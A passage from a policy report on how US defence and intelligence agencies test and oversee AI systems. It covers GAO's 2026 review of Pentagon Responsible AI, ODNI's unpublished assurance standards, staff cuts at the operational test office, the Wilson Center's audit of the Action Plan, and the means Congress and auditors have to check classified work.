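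Two other parts of that programme could affect testing. ODNI was setting up a shared repository of authorisations, and it was aligning systems and policies with the Pentagon, including joint use of classified commercial cloud services. The repository could let one agency skip the security review of a translation model that another had already approved. However, that approval would cover only whether the model may run on a classified network, so the agency would still have to test how well it translates the dialects its own analysts hear.

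ODNI does not appear to have published the framework or the standards since then. A July 2026 copy of the intelligence agencies' web page *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* listed four documents, none of which was an assurance standard: the 2020 principles, the ethics framework that accompanied them, the Framework issued with NSM-25, and interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models (large, general-purpose models).

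NSPM-11 may have disrupted the work. A draft begun by March could not have used the memorandum's four qualities, which Trump defined in June, or the TEVV methods, which were not due until October. ODNI could reasonably wait and write one set of standards that satisfies the Action Plan, section 6603 and NSPM-11 together. In the meantime, the agencies share only the brief testing rules in ICD 505, unless ODNI has issued something in secret.

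### GAO's review of the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon carries out Responsible AI. The audit began in September 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and included a survey of ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and describes the case summaries as current through March 2026.

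Nine of the ten had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. The answers about individual systems were weaker. Four respondents told GAO that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four had not identified operational risks. Seven expected the system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know whether they would be monitored at all.

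The answer about requirements matters most to testers. If nobody has written a tenet into the requirements for the vehicle finder, its test team has nothing to verify on that point, even if committees oversee the project. But ten cases are too few to show how common the problem is. GAO did not design its sample to represent the department, and even in a random sample, four such answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

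Some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where a team might be testing its most sensitive systems. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The 2024 manual is meant to prevent that problem by having testers help negotiate access before a contract is signed, but this does not help with contracts already in force.

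The department also does not know exactly how much AI it has. Officials from the CDAO's office counted 378 uses in February 2026 but told GAO that they were seeking more information and that the true number was probably higher. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028, and it cannot assess a system that it has not identified.

GAO found particular weaknesses in the CDAO's own office. The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for these issues since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped solve. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to find out what others were doing while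 it was building its own governance structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

The Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist, but it had filled only three by February 2026. CDAO officials thought it unlikely that the division would fill the vacancies while it was restructuring after its move under Emil Michael. In April 2026, nearly four years after the department published its implementation plan, CDAO records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

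The plan leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies, so these figures do not mean that three people test 378 systems. The shortage affects shared work, such as revising the toolkits, which the Action Plan asked for in 2025 and Hegseth's strategy made necessary in 2026. GAO reports that another CDAO branch plans to write new AI policies or adjust existing ones. The branch is using "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare real uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and problems with safety or performance. This work is the main evidence that the revision is in progress.

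GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email, and GAO set no completion date. The agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with Pentagon officials' view that the posts would probably stay empty, although the Pentagon could meet the need by moving the work elsewhere.

The Pentagon's record on GAO's earlier recommendations is mixed. It satisfied one on AI strategy in March 2024 by setting up a yearly review of the strategy. Another recommendation was to define and identify the AI workforce. The department told GAO in August 2024 that it would finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later it had provided no further information. Because such recommendations were still open in May 2026, GAO asked Congress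 to consider making them compulsory.

### Staff cuts at the operational test office

The office that wrote the 2024 manual lost about half its staff after Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 people to 46 in late May 2025. The 46 were to be 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly.

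The official argument has some merit, because the armed services' own test organisations carry out most of the trials. The director's office approves test plans for major programmes and reports on the results independently of the service that wants the weapon. After the cuts, a service could still test the vehicle finder on its drone, but fewer people outside the service would have time to ask why all the test flights took place in summer.

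The staff cut came at an especially bad time for AI, because the office still has to write procedures for testers of generative AI and the department is trying to adopt new models within 30 days. The office now has about half as many people to write those procedures. The public record does not show how many of the lost staff worked on AI, so the effect on that work is uncertain.

### The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan

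The Wilson Center published the most complete count for the Action Plan, checking all 103 recommendations against public evidence available on 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit found the clearest progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. Progress was weaker where the work depended on construction, congressional funding, sustained coordination between agencies, or agreements with companies and foreign governments. The auditors, who are sympathetic to the administration, attribute the slow progress on infrastructure mainly to how hard it has become to build in the United States.

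By this reasoning, the IC Standard should have been one of the easier recommendations to carry out, because ODNI leads the work and only has to issue a document. It has not visibly done so, which suggests that agreeing on the content is difficult, that other work came first, or that the standard exists but is secret. The AI test range fits the pattern better, since it needs money and several agencies.

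The method can undercount secret work. If ODNI had issued a classified standard in June, an outside auditor would have had to group it with recommendations that ODNI had ignored. In other respects the count is generous. The Wilson Center considers NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 to be among the strongest evidence of progress on national security, but those memoranda consist mostly of orders to agencies, and none of the deadlines in NSPM-11 had passed when the audit closed. The centre says the next review should look at results, such as better purchasing, rather than whether programmes exist.

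### Checking work that is partly secret

Some of the secrecy is justified. If the army disclosed that the vehicle finder detects only 30% of trucks under netting in winter, an enemy would know how to hide its trucks. But the Pentagon could publish many facts about testing without revealing weaknesses. It could report, for example, that it had assessed 40 major systems, of which 31 passed, six passed with limits on their use and three failed. It could also publish the date of each new policy, even if the text were classified.

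Congress has the strongest means of checking the rest, because its committees control the budget and can receive the recall figures in closed session. To use this access well, members need to ask for numbers. If a briefer says only that a drone is "reliable", they cannot know whether the claim is based on ten flights or 2,302. They would also have to ask how the testers chose the conditions and whether the developers had seen the test data.

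Congress has already required the Pentagon to report more about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must explain waivers of the directive in unclassified form, and according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the same section adds provisions on legal reviews to the annual reporting on lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements matter because the department has volunteered little. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

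Individual members of Congress can also ask questions, but an agency can ignore them more easily than a demand from the committee that writes its budget. In a letter about the coming revision, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. Gallego (2026) also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that an accident could lead an ally to restrict American access to bases or airspace. He requested answers by 26 June.

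Auditors can see classified material and publish what they learn from it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) publicly discusses four Pentagon purchases that auditors chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The auditors found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements. A team that discovers a gap in its contract therefore has no dependable way to warn the next team. All four agencies agreed to change this.

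The Pentagon's inspector general has similar access and works inside the department. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness*, which covers how the CDAO governs and buys AI, is public with redactions. It separates "resolved" recommendations, where managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable action, from "closed" ones, where the inspector general has verified the action. One of its two recommendations was closed and the other only resolved. Congress could use the same distinction for the orders in NSPM-11, since an agency's promise to write TEVV methods is much weaker evidence than an auditor's confirmation that testers are using them. But an inspector general's independence has limits. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

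The public has the least information. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, so outsiders learned the figure of 378 only because GAO reported it. An unclassified summary by type of use and test status would give them a baseline for later years. The Wilson Center proposes that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations of the Action Plan. ODNI would then at least have to say whether an assurance standard exists.

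Lawsuits sometimes reveal facts that no reporting rule covers. The dispute with Anthropic made public that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. But this came out because a company with a large contract at stake could afford to sue, and few outsiders are in that position.
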